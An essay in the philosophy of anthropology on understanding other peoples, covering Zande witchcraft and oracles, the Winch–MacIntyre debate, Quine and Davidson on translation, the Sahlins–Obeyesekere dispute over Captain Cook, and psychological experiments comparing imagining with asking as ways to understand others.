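Unlike a historian of knights, the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard could live among the people he wanted to understand. In the late 1920s he spent about twenty months with the Azande, in the region between the Nile and the Uele river in Central Africa. Philosophers have argued about his book *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) ever since it came out. He had learned how the Azande reasoned but still thought much of what they believed was false, and his readers disagree about whether an interpreter is entitled to make that judgment.

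### Witchcraft and the second spear

*The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of Evans-Pritchard's book, describes a boy who knocked his foot against a stump in a path. The cut festered, and the boy blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump, but said he had been looking out for stumps, as all Azande do, and would have seen this one if nobody had bewitched him. He also took the festering as a sign of witchcraft, because cuts usually close quickly.

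The best-known example is a granary that collapses on people sitting in its shade. The Azande know that termites eat the supports and that people sit there to escape the heat. They also want to know why it fell when these particular people were underneath. A European would call the timing a coincidence, but a Zande would attribute it to witchcraft. The Azande call witchcraft the "second spear", a term from hunting, where the man who throws the second spear into an animal shares the meat with the man who threw the first. If an elephant kills a man, the elephant is the first spear and witchcraft is the second.

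The Azande do not accept witchcraft as an excuse for lying or adultery. When a man who had lied to Evans-Pritchard tried to blame witchcraft, everybody present laughed at him. Evans-Pritchard (1935), in *Witchcraft*, adds that the Azande attribute avoidable mistakes in farming or hunting to incompetence. They think witchcraft comes from a person who feels hatred, envy or greed, so it is the one cause of a misfortune that the victim can do something about, once he knows that person's name.

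### The poison oracle

The Azande consulted oracles to get the name, and they trusted the poison oracle, *benge*, most. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes a photograph that Evans-Pritchard took of a consultation. The operator sits on the ground, holds a fowl's beak and pours in the poison, while the questioner sits nearby and speaks to the poison. People held consultations away from their homes, often at the edge of the cultivated land, to keep them secret and to avoid pollution and witchcraft.

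A man whose wife was ill might tell the poison to kill the fowl if a certain neighbour was responsible. Some fowls died and some recovered. A full verdict required a second test, in which he told the poison to spare another fowl if the neighbour was responsible. If both fowls died or both lived, the results contradicted each other and he had no valid answer.

A Zande man whose wife was ill would put to the oracle only the names of people he was on bad terms with. He would ask whether a neighbour's witchcraft was making her ill now, not whether the neighbour was a witch, since anyone might be one. A man the oracle named usually said he was very sorry and had known nothing about it. He then blew water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, which closed the matter unless somebody had died.

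Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison for his own household and neighbours. Dennis and Rooke, in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, quote his remark that he found this as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew. But he never came to believe in witches, who in his view "clearly cannot exist". He thought it useless to argue with the Azande about it, because intellectually the belief was "perfectly coherent". They could always explain a failure by another of their beliefs, for example that witchcraft had interfered with a rite or that someone had broken a taboo. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes his observation that finding an error in one mystical notion only proved another correct.

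### Whether every man in the clan is a witch

One part of the belief seemed incoherent even to Evans-Pritchard. The Azande held that witches have a substance in their bodies, which children inherit from the parent of the same sex. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French, 2011) sets out the difficulty as an argument.

1. All witches, and only witches, have the substance.
2. A witch's children of the same sex always inherit it.
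3. A clan is a group of people related through the male line.
4. A certain man in the clan is a witch.
5. So every man in the clan is a witch.

The argument also assumes that men can get the substance only from their fathers. The witch must then have inherited it from the clan's founder, who must have passed it on to all the other men in the clan. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande saw the sense of this but did not accept the conclusion. Accepting it would have made the whole notion of witchcraft contradictory. He explained that they had no theoretical interest in the subject and never had to face the problem in ordinary life.

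Some philosophers have concluded that the Azande use a different logic. David Cooper proposed in 1975 that they reason with three truth values and treat the premise about inheritance as indeterminate, neither true nor false. Merrilee Salmon replied that they were rejecting a premise, as anyone does when an argument leads to an unacceptable conclusion. Some Azande told Evans-Pritchard that a man's witchcraft substance could stay "cool" and do nothing, and others said that only a witch's close relatives inherited it. They also cut open corpses to look for the substance, and the results so far would have led them to say that not everybody was a witch. Richard Jennings objected that these were individuals' answers, not established Zande doctrine.

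The philosopher Roy Sorensen offers a different diagnosis in *Zande Sorites* (2014). He compares the argument to the ancient puzzle of the heap, or sorites. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet taking enough grains leaves no heap. Most people accept each step, reject the conclusion and don't worry about the inconsistency. Similarly, a witch's brother seems likely to be a witch, and so does that brother's son, but nobody wants to follow the chain through the whole clan. Sorensen thinks this is irrational, but that Europeans are irrational in the same way, which helps explain how Evans-Pritchard could simulate Zande thinking so well.

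The comparison with the puzzle of the heap fits Zande practice better than it fits French's version of the argument, because "always inherit" is not vague. But a European who ignores the puzzle has not adopted a special logic, and Sorensen and Salmon both explain the Zande evidence without one.

### Winch's reply

Peter Winch made the Azande famous among philosophers with his essay *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). He had never been to Zandeland and took his facts from Evans-Pritchard. According to a paper of the same title by Mounce (1973), the two men agreed that the Azande explain things differently from Europeans because they live in a different kind of society, not because their brains are different. Winch disagreed with Evans-Pritchard's further claim that scientific notions accord with objective reality and Zande notions of witchcraft do not.

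Winch objected that this treats science as the only activity in which people distinguish what is real from what is not. Sharrock (2009), in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality*, gives everyday examples. Someone who asks whether a five-pound note is real wants to know if it is forged, and someone who asks whether a leg is real wants to know if it is artificial. They would check in quite different ways. The Azande also use the poison oracle to distinguish real victims of witchcraft from apparent ones, and they do so without testing a hypothesis as a scientist would.

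Winch therefore thought that Europeans create the contradiction about inheritance by pressing Zande ideas to a conclusion that no Zande would draw. In his view, this treats the ideas as a theory, which they were never meant to be. Evans-Pritchard's own evidence supports Winch, since people who ask only whether a neighbour is harming them now have no use for a list of all the witches in the clan.

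Winch also suggested that Zande magic may express the recognition that crops can fail and people can die whatever anyone does, and that it may give people a way to deal with the resentments that follow, so that life can go on. He compared it with Christian prayer, in which a person may ask for something while accepting that God may not grant it.

This works well for the man who blows water from his mouth, but less well for the husband, who wants to know *which* neighbour is responsible and would hardly bother with a second fowl if he did not care whether the first answer was right. The boy with the bad foot was arguing about causes, and so was Kisanga, a skilled woodcarver who used to complain to Evans-Pritchard that jealous neighbours made his bowls split. When Evans-Pritchard said that people were well disposed towards Kisanga, he held out a split bowl as evidence.

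Other attempts to treat strange beliefs as symbolic have had the same problem. In 1894 a traveller reported that the Bororo of Brazil insisted "We are red macaws". According to French, the anthropologist Jon Christopher Crocker later found that only the men say this. Bororo women keep macaws as pets, and the men, who depend on the women in important ways, are commenting ironically on their own position. But they also believe literally that men and macaws are in touch with spirits.

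The anthropologist Robin Horton took the opposite view to Winch's. *Some problems about rationality* (Lukes, 1967) reports Horton's argument that traditional African religion looks for hidden causes just as science does, and sometimes finds real ones. A diviner who traces an illness to a quarrel may be right that the quarrel has something to do with it. Horton's view accounts better for Kisanga, and Winch's for the apology. There is no obvious reason why one set of practices should not serve both purposes.

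### MacIntyre's objection, and what Winch conceded

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought an interpreter could not avoid judging whether a belief is rational. He wrote in 1962 that if the criteria a society takes to be rational really are rational, an explanation of why it does so should begin by saying that. The Azande think termites eat wood because they have seen it happen, so this belief needs no special explanation. Their trust in magic does need one, so Evans-Pritchard asked why they did not see that their magic was futile, and listed twenty-two reasons. He would not have looked for these reasons if he had thought the magic worked.

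Winch replied that MacIntyre was using "intelligible" in two senses. MacIntyre wanted to make it intelligible to us why certain people find their own practices intelligible when the practices are in fact unintelligible. Winch thought that in calling them unintelligible, MacIntyre was assuming that our present standards are the right ones to apply, when an interpreter may first have to extend them. MacIntyre's example was an Aboriginal Australian practice of carrying a stick or stone that people treat as the carrier's soul. He thought the practice made no sense. Winch compared it to a lover who carries a lock of the beloved's hair, loses it, and feels guilty enough to ask for forgiveness.

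The comparison makes the practice much less baffling, but it does not show that MacIntyre was wrong about explanation. The lover knows the hair is only hair. If the people with the sticks believe that losing one will make them ill, an interpreter can still ask whether it does, and the answer will affect how the interpreter explains the belief.

MacIntyre also objected that people sometimes become dissatisfied with their own standards and change them, as Europeans did when they stopped believing in witches. *Beyond Reason*, an essay on the whole debate, considers this an obvious problem for Winch. Such changes are hard to understand if people can criticise a way of life only by the standards it already has. Winch could answer that the standards of any way of life are loose enough for people to extend them, as he asked interpreters to do with their own. MacIntyre later moved much closer to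 Winch's position.

Winch said that standards of rationality sometimes differ between societies, and critics have often called him a relativist. But he also said that people's beliefs must be open to checking against something independent of them, and that giving this up would lead to extreme relativism. He accepted that any way of thinking we could grasp must involve some demand for consistency, although only a study of the people's lives can show what counts as consistent for them. He also began his essay by saying that the Azande hold beliefs "we cannot possibly share". Sharrock concludes that Winch cannot have thought societies were closed to outsiders, since Winch corrected Evans-Pritchard using Evans-Pritchard's own descriptions.

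Sharrock is right about this. However, although Winch said that there must be an independent check and that the oracle distinguishes real from apparent witchcraft, he did not say what independent check could show the Azande that the oracle itself was wrong.

### Quine's linguist

Winch and MacIntyre could argue about the Azande because Evans-Pritchard had already translated what the Azande said. The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked in *Word and Object* (1960) how anyone could translate an unknown language without an interpreter, a dictionary or a related language. In his example, a rabbit runs past and a local person says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", tries the word on other occasions, and notes when people agree or disagree.

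But whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and a brief stage in its history, so pointing to one is pointing to all three. The linguist could try to ask whether this gavagai is the *same* as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could keep any of the three translations of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of "same". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do and still disagree, and that there would be no fact about which was correct.

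In practice, a linguist would choose "rabbit" because that is what they would have said themselves. Quine thought this was sensible. He also thought that if a translation makes people say something absurd, the translation is more likely to be at fault than the people. A linguist who hears people assent to what seems to mean "It is raining and it is not raining" should recheck which word means "not". This is one version of the principle of charity, a name Quine took from the philosopher Neil Wilson.

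Donald Davidson built on Quine's work and gave charity a larger role. He argued that what people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. A linguist who knew that the speaker believed a rabbit was there could work out what "gavagai" meant, and one who knew what the word meant could work out the belief, but at the start the linguist knows neither. Davidson's solution was to work out the meanings by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent by the linguist's own standards. He thought the linguist could not begin without this assumption, so he did not regard it as generosity.

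Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that charity can lead us to interpret a false remark as a true one. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and he happens to be a philosopher. Taking Paul's remark to be about the man in the garden would make it true, but it is obviously about the man in front of him, and is false.

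Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which interpreters assume, as far as possible, that other people's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected in the same way as their own. They therefore expect others to make the mistakes they would have made in the same position, such as taking a glass of water for a martini.

A translator who applied the principle of charity crudely might decide that the Zande word for witchcraft means "ill will" or "bad luck", so that most of what the Azande say about it is true. But that translation doesn't fit their practice of cutting open a corpse to look for witchcraft inside it. Under the principle of humanity, the word can mean witchcraft and the belief can be false. The translator considers what they would have believed if they had grown up where chiefs and neighbours all relied on the oracle and could explain its every failure. They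 would probably have believed the same as everyone else, which is close to what Evans-Pritchard thought. However, this principle depends on simulation, so the translator has to know what to imagine.

### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Davidson went on to argue in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that no people could think in a way wholly closed to us. A conceptual scheme is a way of dividing up the world or organising experience, and Davidson assumed that people who have one express it in a language.

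1. If another people had a wholly different conceptual scheme, we could not translate their language into ours.
2. To call what they had a conceptual scheme, we would have to suppose that it fitted the world or their experience, which comes to saying that their sentences were largely true.
3. We have no idea of what it is for sentences to be true in a language that does not depend on translating them into a language we know.
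4. So we can make no sense of a scheme that is largely true but that we cannot translate.

The third premise comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. He held that an adequate definition of truth for a language must imply, for each of its sentences, a statement of when that sentence is true. For German, it must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

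Davidson dealt separately with languages that we could translate only in part. An interpreter has to find a great deal of agreement about everything else to locate the part that resists translation. Even then, it may be impossible to say whether the speakers have a different concept or merely a different belief. He did not conclude that everybody shares one conceptual scheme, because if the idea of different schemes makes no sense, neither does the idea of a shared one.

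The main objection, from Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986), is that Davidson confuses what we can recognise with what can exist. People with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand general relativity. If one of them argued like Davidson, he would wrongly conclude that he could understand everything in physics. Likewise, there might be creatures who understand things we never could.

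A defender of Davidson can reply that this man shares most of his language with the physicists and knows that they are talking, so the example shows a partial failure of understanding, not a scheme that is completely closed to him. Nagel still seems right that our inability to make sense of something does not show that it could not exist. Davidson's argument is better taken as showing that we could never have good grounds for saying we had found a scheme completely closed to us.

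The third premise faces a different objection. In the 1980s, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that learning a language is not the same as translating it. Children learn their first language without translating it into anything, and an adult who becomes bilingual may find words in the new language with no equivalent in the old one. Winch thought that the Zande idea of magic had no such equivalent, and that interpreters had to extend their categories to include it instead of fitting it into the ones they already had. If Kuhn is right, people may understand something they cannot translate. In any case, Davidson's argument does not apply to the Azande, since Evans-Pritchard translated nearly everything they told him.

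### Captain Cook in Hawaii

The British navigator James Cook reached the island of Hawaii with two ships in late 1778. Lukes (2000) briefly describes what followed in *Different cultures, different rationalities?* The ships arrived during the Makahiki, the yearly festival when the god Lono, an exiled and deposed king, returned from the mythical land of Kahiki and nature was reborn. Priests carried Lono's image clockwise round the island. The festival ended with a sham battle that reaffirmed the power of the reigning king, who embodied another god, Ku.

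Cook's ships also sailed clockwise round the island. When he came ashore in January 1779, the Hawaiians took him through temple rituals in which they wrapped him in cloth, held out his arms and fed him stinking pork. An old sailor named Willie Watman died, and at his burial the Hawaiians made the offerings that went with a human sacrifice. The British took the shrine's fence and images for firewood.

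They left in early February, but a foremast failed and they had to come back a week later. This time the islanders were hostile. Some of them stole one of the ships' boats, and the British killed an islander. Cook landed with armed men to take the king hostage. A crowd of two or three thousand gathered, a fight broke out, and Cook died in it on 14 February.

The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in several books that the Hawaiians saw Cook as a form of the god Lono. The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that Europeans had invented the story that Hawaiians took Cook for a god, and that Sahlins was repeating it without meaning to. Sahlins answered with *How "Natives" Think* (1995). Both argued from the same documents, mainly the journals of Cook's crews and later accounts by Hawaiians.

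| What the documents report | Sahlins | Obeyesekere |
|---|---|---|
| The ships came during the Makahiki and went round the island clockwise | Cook arrived when and how Lono should | Hawaiians could tell Cook's great ships from the tiny canoe they floated for Lono |
| The rituals in the temple | Priests welcomed the god | Hawaiians installed Cook as a chief |
| The visitors spoke no Hawaiian and said they came from "Britannee" | Lono was foreign, and gods came from beyond the horizon | Nobody with common sense would have taken them for Polynesian gods |
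| Hawaiians and sailors spoke of Cook as Lono | Good evidence of what Hawaiians believed | European myth, which missionaries later taught to Hawaiians |
| The killing of Cook | He had come back out of season and become the king's rival | Feeding two ships had used up the islanders' food |

### Two ideas of reason

Obeyesekere started from what he called practical rationality, the ability to weigh a problem and the consequences of each way of dealing with it. He thought this ability was part of human biology, and that no people could farm, fight wars or invent anything without it. In his view, culture affects what people perceive but does not stop them telling one thing from another. He was also reacting against a long European tradition that treated "natives" as unable to think for themselves. The claim that Hawaiians could not tell an English captain from a god seemed to him to belong to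 that tradition.

Sahlins thought that Obeyesekere had mistaken one European view of the world for reason itself. On that view, nature contains only material things, which people come to know by using them. For the Hawaiians, gods and human beings could pass into one another. Their word *akua*, which English speakers translate as "god", could apply to a man or a sweet potato. A Hawaiian could see that Cook was a man but had to judge whether he was also Lono, and the season, the route and the rituals all suggested that he was. After the priests had wrapped him in cloth and held out his arms, he also looked like Lono's image.

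These ideas largely determine how each man reads the documents. In inverse planning terms, Obeyesekere began with a very low prior that the Hawaiians believed Cook was Lono. He also had another explanation for every report of this belief, so hardly any testimony could have raised his estimate. Missionaries reached Hawaii only in 1820, so he could not blame them for the crews' 1779 journals and had to explain those by the sailors' own expectations. Sahlins had the opposite problem, because if taking a fence for firewood can count as part of a ritual, it is hard to say what the British could have done that would have been evidence against his view.

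Sahlins nevertheless explains the temple rituals better, because he can say why the priests held out Cook's arms. Obeyesekere's account of the killing is simpler and may be just as good, since feeding two ships' crews takes a great deal of food. The two explanations of Cook's death are also compatible, because people who had run short of food had good reason to resent a god who came back out of season.

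### Lukes's verdict

Lukes prefers Sahlins's way of interpreting the Hawaiians, which connects each event with their whole society and its ideas about the world. He thinks Obeyesekere was right to be suspicious of missionaries and sailors. But Obeyesekere kept writing that something was "hard to believe" or "natural to suppose", and so replaced what was strange about the Hawaiians with what was familiar to himself. This reminded Lukes of Davidson's principle of charity. Lukes had recommended both charity and humanity to anthropologists in 1982, but he now says Obeyesekere convinced him that he had been wrong.

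He may have given up too much. Under the principle of charity, people must be right in most of their beliefs overall, but they can still be wrong about Cook. The principle of humanity seems to favour Sahlins. Someone who had grown up expecting a god to arrive from over the horizon at a certain season, and then saw two enormous ships arrive that way at that time, might well have taken Cook for the god. If Obeyesekere was wrong, it was because he imagined the Hawaiians' situation without enough of their beliefs.

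Lukes does not accept Sahlins's slogan, "different cultures, different rationalities". Sahlins could say what the Hawaiians believed about Cook, and explain why they took him for Lono, only by assuming that they could recognise a man, a ship and a season, and draw inferences from them. Lukes had already argued in 1967 that anyone who has a language must share some standards of truth and logic, while other standards, such as what makes a good reason for a particular belief, depend on the context. Sahlins's evidence shows that these context-dependent standards differ between cultures.

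Lukes applies the same argument to Winch. Everybody has to understand, predict and control their surroundings to some extent, whatever else they do with their rituals. The Azande wanted to know who was making them ill, so it must have mattered to them whether the oracle could tell them. We take their question seriously by asking whether it could, even if the answer is no.

### What inference, simulation and immersion contributed

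Evans-Pritchard relied on inference more than his life among the Azande might suggest. He found it useless to ask people what they thought about witchcraft, because the question was too general for anyone to answer. He worked out the principles from dozens of particular misfortunes, including those for which nobody blamed witchcraft. Sahlins did much the same with the Hawaiian ritual calendar. Both learned a great deal by inference about which events occurred together, but other readers could accept nearly all of their findings and still disagree about what those findings meant.

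Because Evans-Pritchard lived with the Azande, they could correct him. When he gave the boy his own explanation of the cut, the boy told him what it left out. After a while, Evans-Pritchard could apply the idea of witchcraft as spontaneously as the Azande did, which is good evidence that he could simulate their thinking, although it did not make him share their belief. Obeyesekere could not consult the Hawaiians of 1779, who could have told him that he was imagining the wrong kind of god. Cook's sailors did meet the Hawaiians, but they knew little of the language and stayed only a few weeks.

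None of these methods could have brought Evans-Pritchard and the Azande to agree about witches, because they disagreed about the world and could have gone on disagreeing even if they had understood each other perfectly. More fieldwork would not have reconciled Winch and MacIntyre either. They accepted the same reports about fowls and poison but differed over whether an interpreter should judge the practice by the standards of science. Fieldwork might have helped with the narrower question of how far the Azande treated the oracle as a source of information and how far as a way of making peace. *Beyond Reason* argues, with some justification, that an enormous philosophical literature rests on very little evidence about actual peoples.

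The missing evidence for Hawaii is probably lost. Sahlins and Obeyesekere both accepted that different Hawaiians saw Cook differently. Sahlins added that the chiefs and priests controlled the land and could make other Hawaiians contribute to the offerings, whatever those people believed. A farmer who gave up a pig may have believed that he was feeding a god, or only that he had to obey a priest, and a sailor watching from the deck could not have told which.

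## How to tell whether someone has been understood

Suppose one of Cook's sailors had guessed that the farmer gave up his pig to feed a god. He could have checked this by predicting what the farmer would do next, by trying to apply Hawaiian ideas about gods to new cases, or by asking. He could also have considered how well the guess made sense of the gift or, if he had stayed for years, whether he could pass for a Hawaiian. Each of these is a test of understanding, a criterion for judging whether an interpreter has understood someone.

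A test is sufficient if anyone who passes it must understand the person, and necessary if anyone who understands the person must be able to pass it. Passing a test that is neither can still be evidence of understanding, just as a fever is evidence of an infection.

### Predicting what someone will do

People can predict behaviour that makes no sense to them, as Schroeder's example of the bed salesman showed. They can also predict well without knowing anything about the other person. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) cites a study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed their partner agreed with them. A husband who did this would usually be right, because couples tend to have similar tastes. But he would have learned nothing about his wife, and would not know when to expect her to disagree.

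Understanding someone does not require being able to predict what they will do, either. A woman with two job offers may be so torn that her closest friend, who knows exactly what she likes and fears about each, cannot say which she will take. Someone who knows her less well might confidently pick one and be right. Still, an interpreter whose predictions keep failing has probably missed something. Even a historian can use this test, by predicting the contents of a newly discovered letter before reading it.

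### Going on in new cases

A visitor who has learned what knights count as a slight should be able to tell whether a new remark, perhaps about a man's dog, would be one. This differs from predicting behaviour because the visitor has to use the knights' own concept, and can apply it even to cases that will never arise. Evans-Pritchard passed this test when he found himself applying the idea of witchcraft as the Azande did.

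A clerk who has recorded every quarrel at court for thirty years might sort new remarks into slights and harmless jokes without a mistake, yet have no idea why anyone would mind a remark about a dog. To reveal what he doesn't understand, we would have to ask about other things, such as what apology a knight would accept, or how a knight would feel if his son let an insult pass. If the clerk could answer all these questions too, it would be hard to say what he still didn't understand.

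Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to add 2 and writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. He thinks he is carrying on in the same way. Anyone watching him up to 1000 would have said he understood, so no number of correct answers can rule out a misunderstanding that hasn't yet led to a mistake.

Understanding someone seems to require some ability to apply what one has learned to new cases. A reader who can repeat everything in Evans-Pritchard's book, but has nothing to say about a misfortune it doesn't mention, has only memorised the book. An interpreter need not get every new case right, since knights themselves must have disagreed about borderline remarks.

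### Passing as a member

In the imitation games, people who had spent years listening to a group could often pass as members, although this depended partly on the judge's questions. Even with a perfect judge, passing would not show that someone understood a particular person, because real members pass automatically and still misunderstand one another. Wittgenstein and Sraffa belonged to the same small academic world, but their friendship still broke down.

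Someone can understand others without being able to pass as one of them. A mother may understand her two-year-old well, but she could not pass as a two-year-old. Evans-Pritchard could probably never have passed as a Zande, however much he knew about witchcraft, because a Zande judge could have asked about a childhood he did not have. Passing is good evidence that someone knows a group's ways, but weaker evidence that they understand any one person in it.

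### The agreement of the person interpreted

When Evans-Pritchard told the Zande boy that his cut was due to carelessness, the boy told him what this explanation left out. But a lack of corrections doesn't show that an interpreter has understood someone. People often agree with descriptions that are vague or flattering, which is why so many recognise themselves in horoscopes. They may also agree out of politeness or fear, so a Hawaiian farmer might have accepted almost any account of his gift that a sailor with a musket offered.

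People can also be sincere but wrong. Eyal and colleagues point out that self-reports are a good guide to conscious beliefs and attitudes, but are often inaccurate when people explain their own mental processes. A woman who agrees that she prefers London to Paris is very likely right. If she also agrees that she prefers it because her father hated France, her agreement is much weaker evidence.

An interpretation can be right even if the person doesn't agree with it. A jealous man may angrily deny being jealous, and a dead knight can't be asked. Winch's condition, that interpreters must be able to explain their concepts through those of the people they study, suggests a weaker test, which is that the person should be able to follow the interpretation, whether or not they accept it. The jealous man understands the accusation, and a knight could presumably have understood the suggestion that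 he hated his friend.

### Reasons that make sense of an act

An interpreter may find reasons that would make sense of an act without finding the reasons the person had. Sahlins and Obeyesekere both made sense of what the Hawaiians did, but they cannot both be right about whether the Hawaiians took Cook for Lono. As Spaulding noted about simulation, many different combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour. The person may even have had no reason. If the knight's glove slipped out of his hand, a historian who explains its fall by his sense of honour is wrong, however moving the account.

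Yet if someone did act for a reason, an interpreter who cannot see that reason does not understand the act. The interpreter can see the reason without approving of it or, like the squire who recognised insults, without being able to put it into words. This test does not apply to everything we want to understand about people, since nobody has a reason for being homesick.

None of the five tests is sufficient. Being able to go on in at least some new cases is necessary, and so is grasping the reason for an act that had one. Accurate prediction, passing as a member and the person's agreement are only evidence. An interpreter who passes several tests has a much stronger claim to have understood than one who passes a single test, because the tests fail in different ways. The husband who assumes that his wife agrees with him could not give her reasons, and a historian who invents reasons will eventually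 find a letter that contradicts them. Wittgenstein's pupil shows that even someone who passes all the tests could be wrong, but it would be unreasonable to doubt every interpreter for that reason alone.

### What happens when people imagine being someone else

Psychologists who study how accurately people read each other mostly rely on prediction, because it is the easiest of these tests to score. Eyal and colleagues tested whether people predict better when they imagine being the other person. When they described some of their experiments to 336 people in an online survey, about 68% expected imagining to make people more accurate, 16% expected it to make them less accurate, and 16% expected no difference.

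In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from pictures or short videos. Some named the emotion in a face or posture, for example, and others tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones. The researchers told one group to imagine being the other person and gave a control group no special instructions. Among the 1,103 people in the two groups, those told to imagine being the other person did slightly worse. In the first experiment, they recognised 17.9 out of 24 faces on average, and the control group recognised 19.1.

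Imagining may have failed to help because the participants knew nothing about the strangers. The next nine experiments therefore used couples, or strangers who had just talked or worked through a role-play together. Participants predicted such things as how much the other person would enjoy bowling, a joke or a painting. Imagining still did not help. One group of couples who imagined being their partner guessed more of their partner's opinions exactly right, 6.0 out of 21 compared with 4.9 for the control group. But when the researchers repeated the test with other couples, those who imagined got 4.0 and the control group got 4.6.

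Over all 25 experiments, imagining made people less accurate by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.32. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group that imagined would score higher than a random person from the control group about 44% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if imagining had no effect.

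The participants did follow the instruction. They took longer, said they had tried harder to see the other person's point of view, and became better at setting aside what they knew. In an adult version of the story about Maxi's chocolate, a girl, Vicki, puts her violin in a blue container, and while Vicki is out her sister moves it to a red one. Participants who imagined being Vicki gave a lower probability that she would look in the red container first than those who did not. But setting aside one's own view only helps when that view is a bad guide to the other person's, and these participants did not replace it with anything better.

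The experiments show that telling people to imagine harder does not make them more accurate. They do not show that simulation is useless, because the control group was free to imagine too. Someone who wonders whether her husband would enjoy bowling will probably picture him bowling without being told to. The result also fits the objection that simulation cannot supply the information it depends on.

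### Asking the other person

The last experiment took place in a laboratory with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with each of 20 statements of opinion. Beforehand, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. Their partners answered in ordinary words, so they still had to turn the answers into numbers.

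| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

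The average error of those who asked about everything was 1.85 standard deviations lower than the control group's. By the same calculation as before, a randomly chosen member of that group would be more accurate than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 90% of the time. The average error of those who imagined was 0.68 standard deviations higher than the control group's.

The participants had almost no idea of this. They believed they had got about 14 answers exactly right when on average they had got about 6, and those who had asked were not significantly more confident than those who had not. Epley and Eyal argue in *Through a looking glass, darkly* (2019) that people undervalue the best ways of understanding others because they cannot tell whether a method is working while they are using it.

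Unsurprisingly, people do better after asking about the very things they have to predict. Eyal and colleagues compare this to students asking a teacher for the answers to an exam. Participants who had discussed half the statements did no better than the control group on the other half. They had learned some of their partner's opinions, but this did not help them predict the others. This may be because the researchers had chosen unrelated statements, so that knowing one opinion was no help in predicting another. Real conversations are usually more connected, and a few years of them might produce quite different results.

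Although asking works well, people often don't ask, or ask only a little. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three experiments on this. In one, 46 people at a Dutch university predicted how happy a partner would be with various ways of dividing imaginary money between them. They could ask the partner anything in a chat window, but only 12 did. Those who asked were no more accurate, perhaps because most people feel much the same about getting less money than somebody else. In the other two experiments, people predicted what a partner thought products cost, or the partner's attitudes to a range of topics. Asking improved these predictions, which supports the result with the couples. When predicting attitudes, 70% asked something but only 12.5% asked thoroughly. People who felt confident were less likely to ask, and telling participants that asking was the best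 strategy did not make them ask more.

### Seeing what the other person sees

Imagining worked much better in five experiments reported in *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective* (Zhou, Majka and Epley, 2017). A stranger looked at 50 pictures, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and rated how each one made them feel. Other people then tried to predict the ratings by either watching a video of the stranger's face or looking at the pictures themselves. Those who looked at the pictures were substantially more accurate.

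Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Other People Requires 'Being' Them, Not Reading Them* (2017) reports that in one experiment, predictors who saw the pictures were, 92% of the time, more accurate than those who saw only the face. If this compares randomly chosen members of the two groups, the difference is about 2 standard deviations. A third group saw both the face and the picture, and did no better than those who saw only the picture.

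However, participants expected the video to help and overestimated how well they had done with it, even after trying both methods. Zhou and colleagues found that participants overestimated how much a face reveals and underestimated how similarly people react to the same thing.

Zhou and colleagues call looking at the pictures "simulation", but their results are compatible with those of Eyal and colleagues. Eyal and colleagues told people to imagine being someone else, which adds no information about that person. Zhou and colleagues showed people the pictures, which do add information, because predictors can notice their own reactions and assume that the stranger felt much the same. Asking the person adds information more directly. Someone who wants to know how a friend felt at a funeral would therefore do better to have been there, or to ask, than to imagine it more vividly.

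### Why a blindfold can mislead

Students who wore blindfolds in experiments by Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven came away with a low opinion of what blind people can do. By the reasoning above, the blindfolds should have helped them understand blind people, because they seemed to put the students in the same situation. Lock, in *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help* (2015), describes how the students sorted coins and tried to fill a glass from a pitcher without knowing that its spout was closed. Students who simulated other impairments, such as amputation, judged blind people less harshly. The blindfolded students also expected to be less capable and slower to adjust if they went blind themselves than students without blindfolds did.

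The exercise was too short to show what years of blindness are like, and it left out difficulties that a blindfold cannot reproduce. Silverman, who is blind, says that much of the disability she experiences comes from things like badly designed websites rather than from being unable to see.

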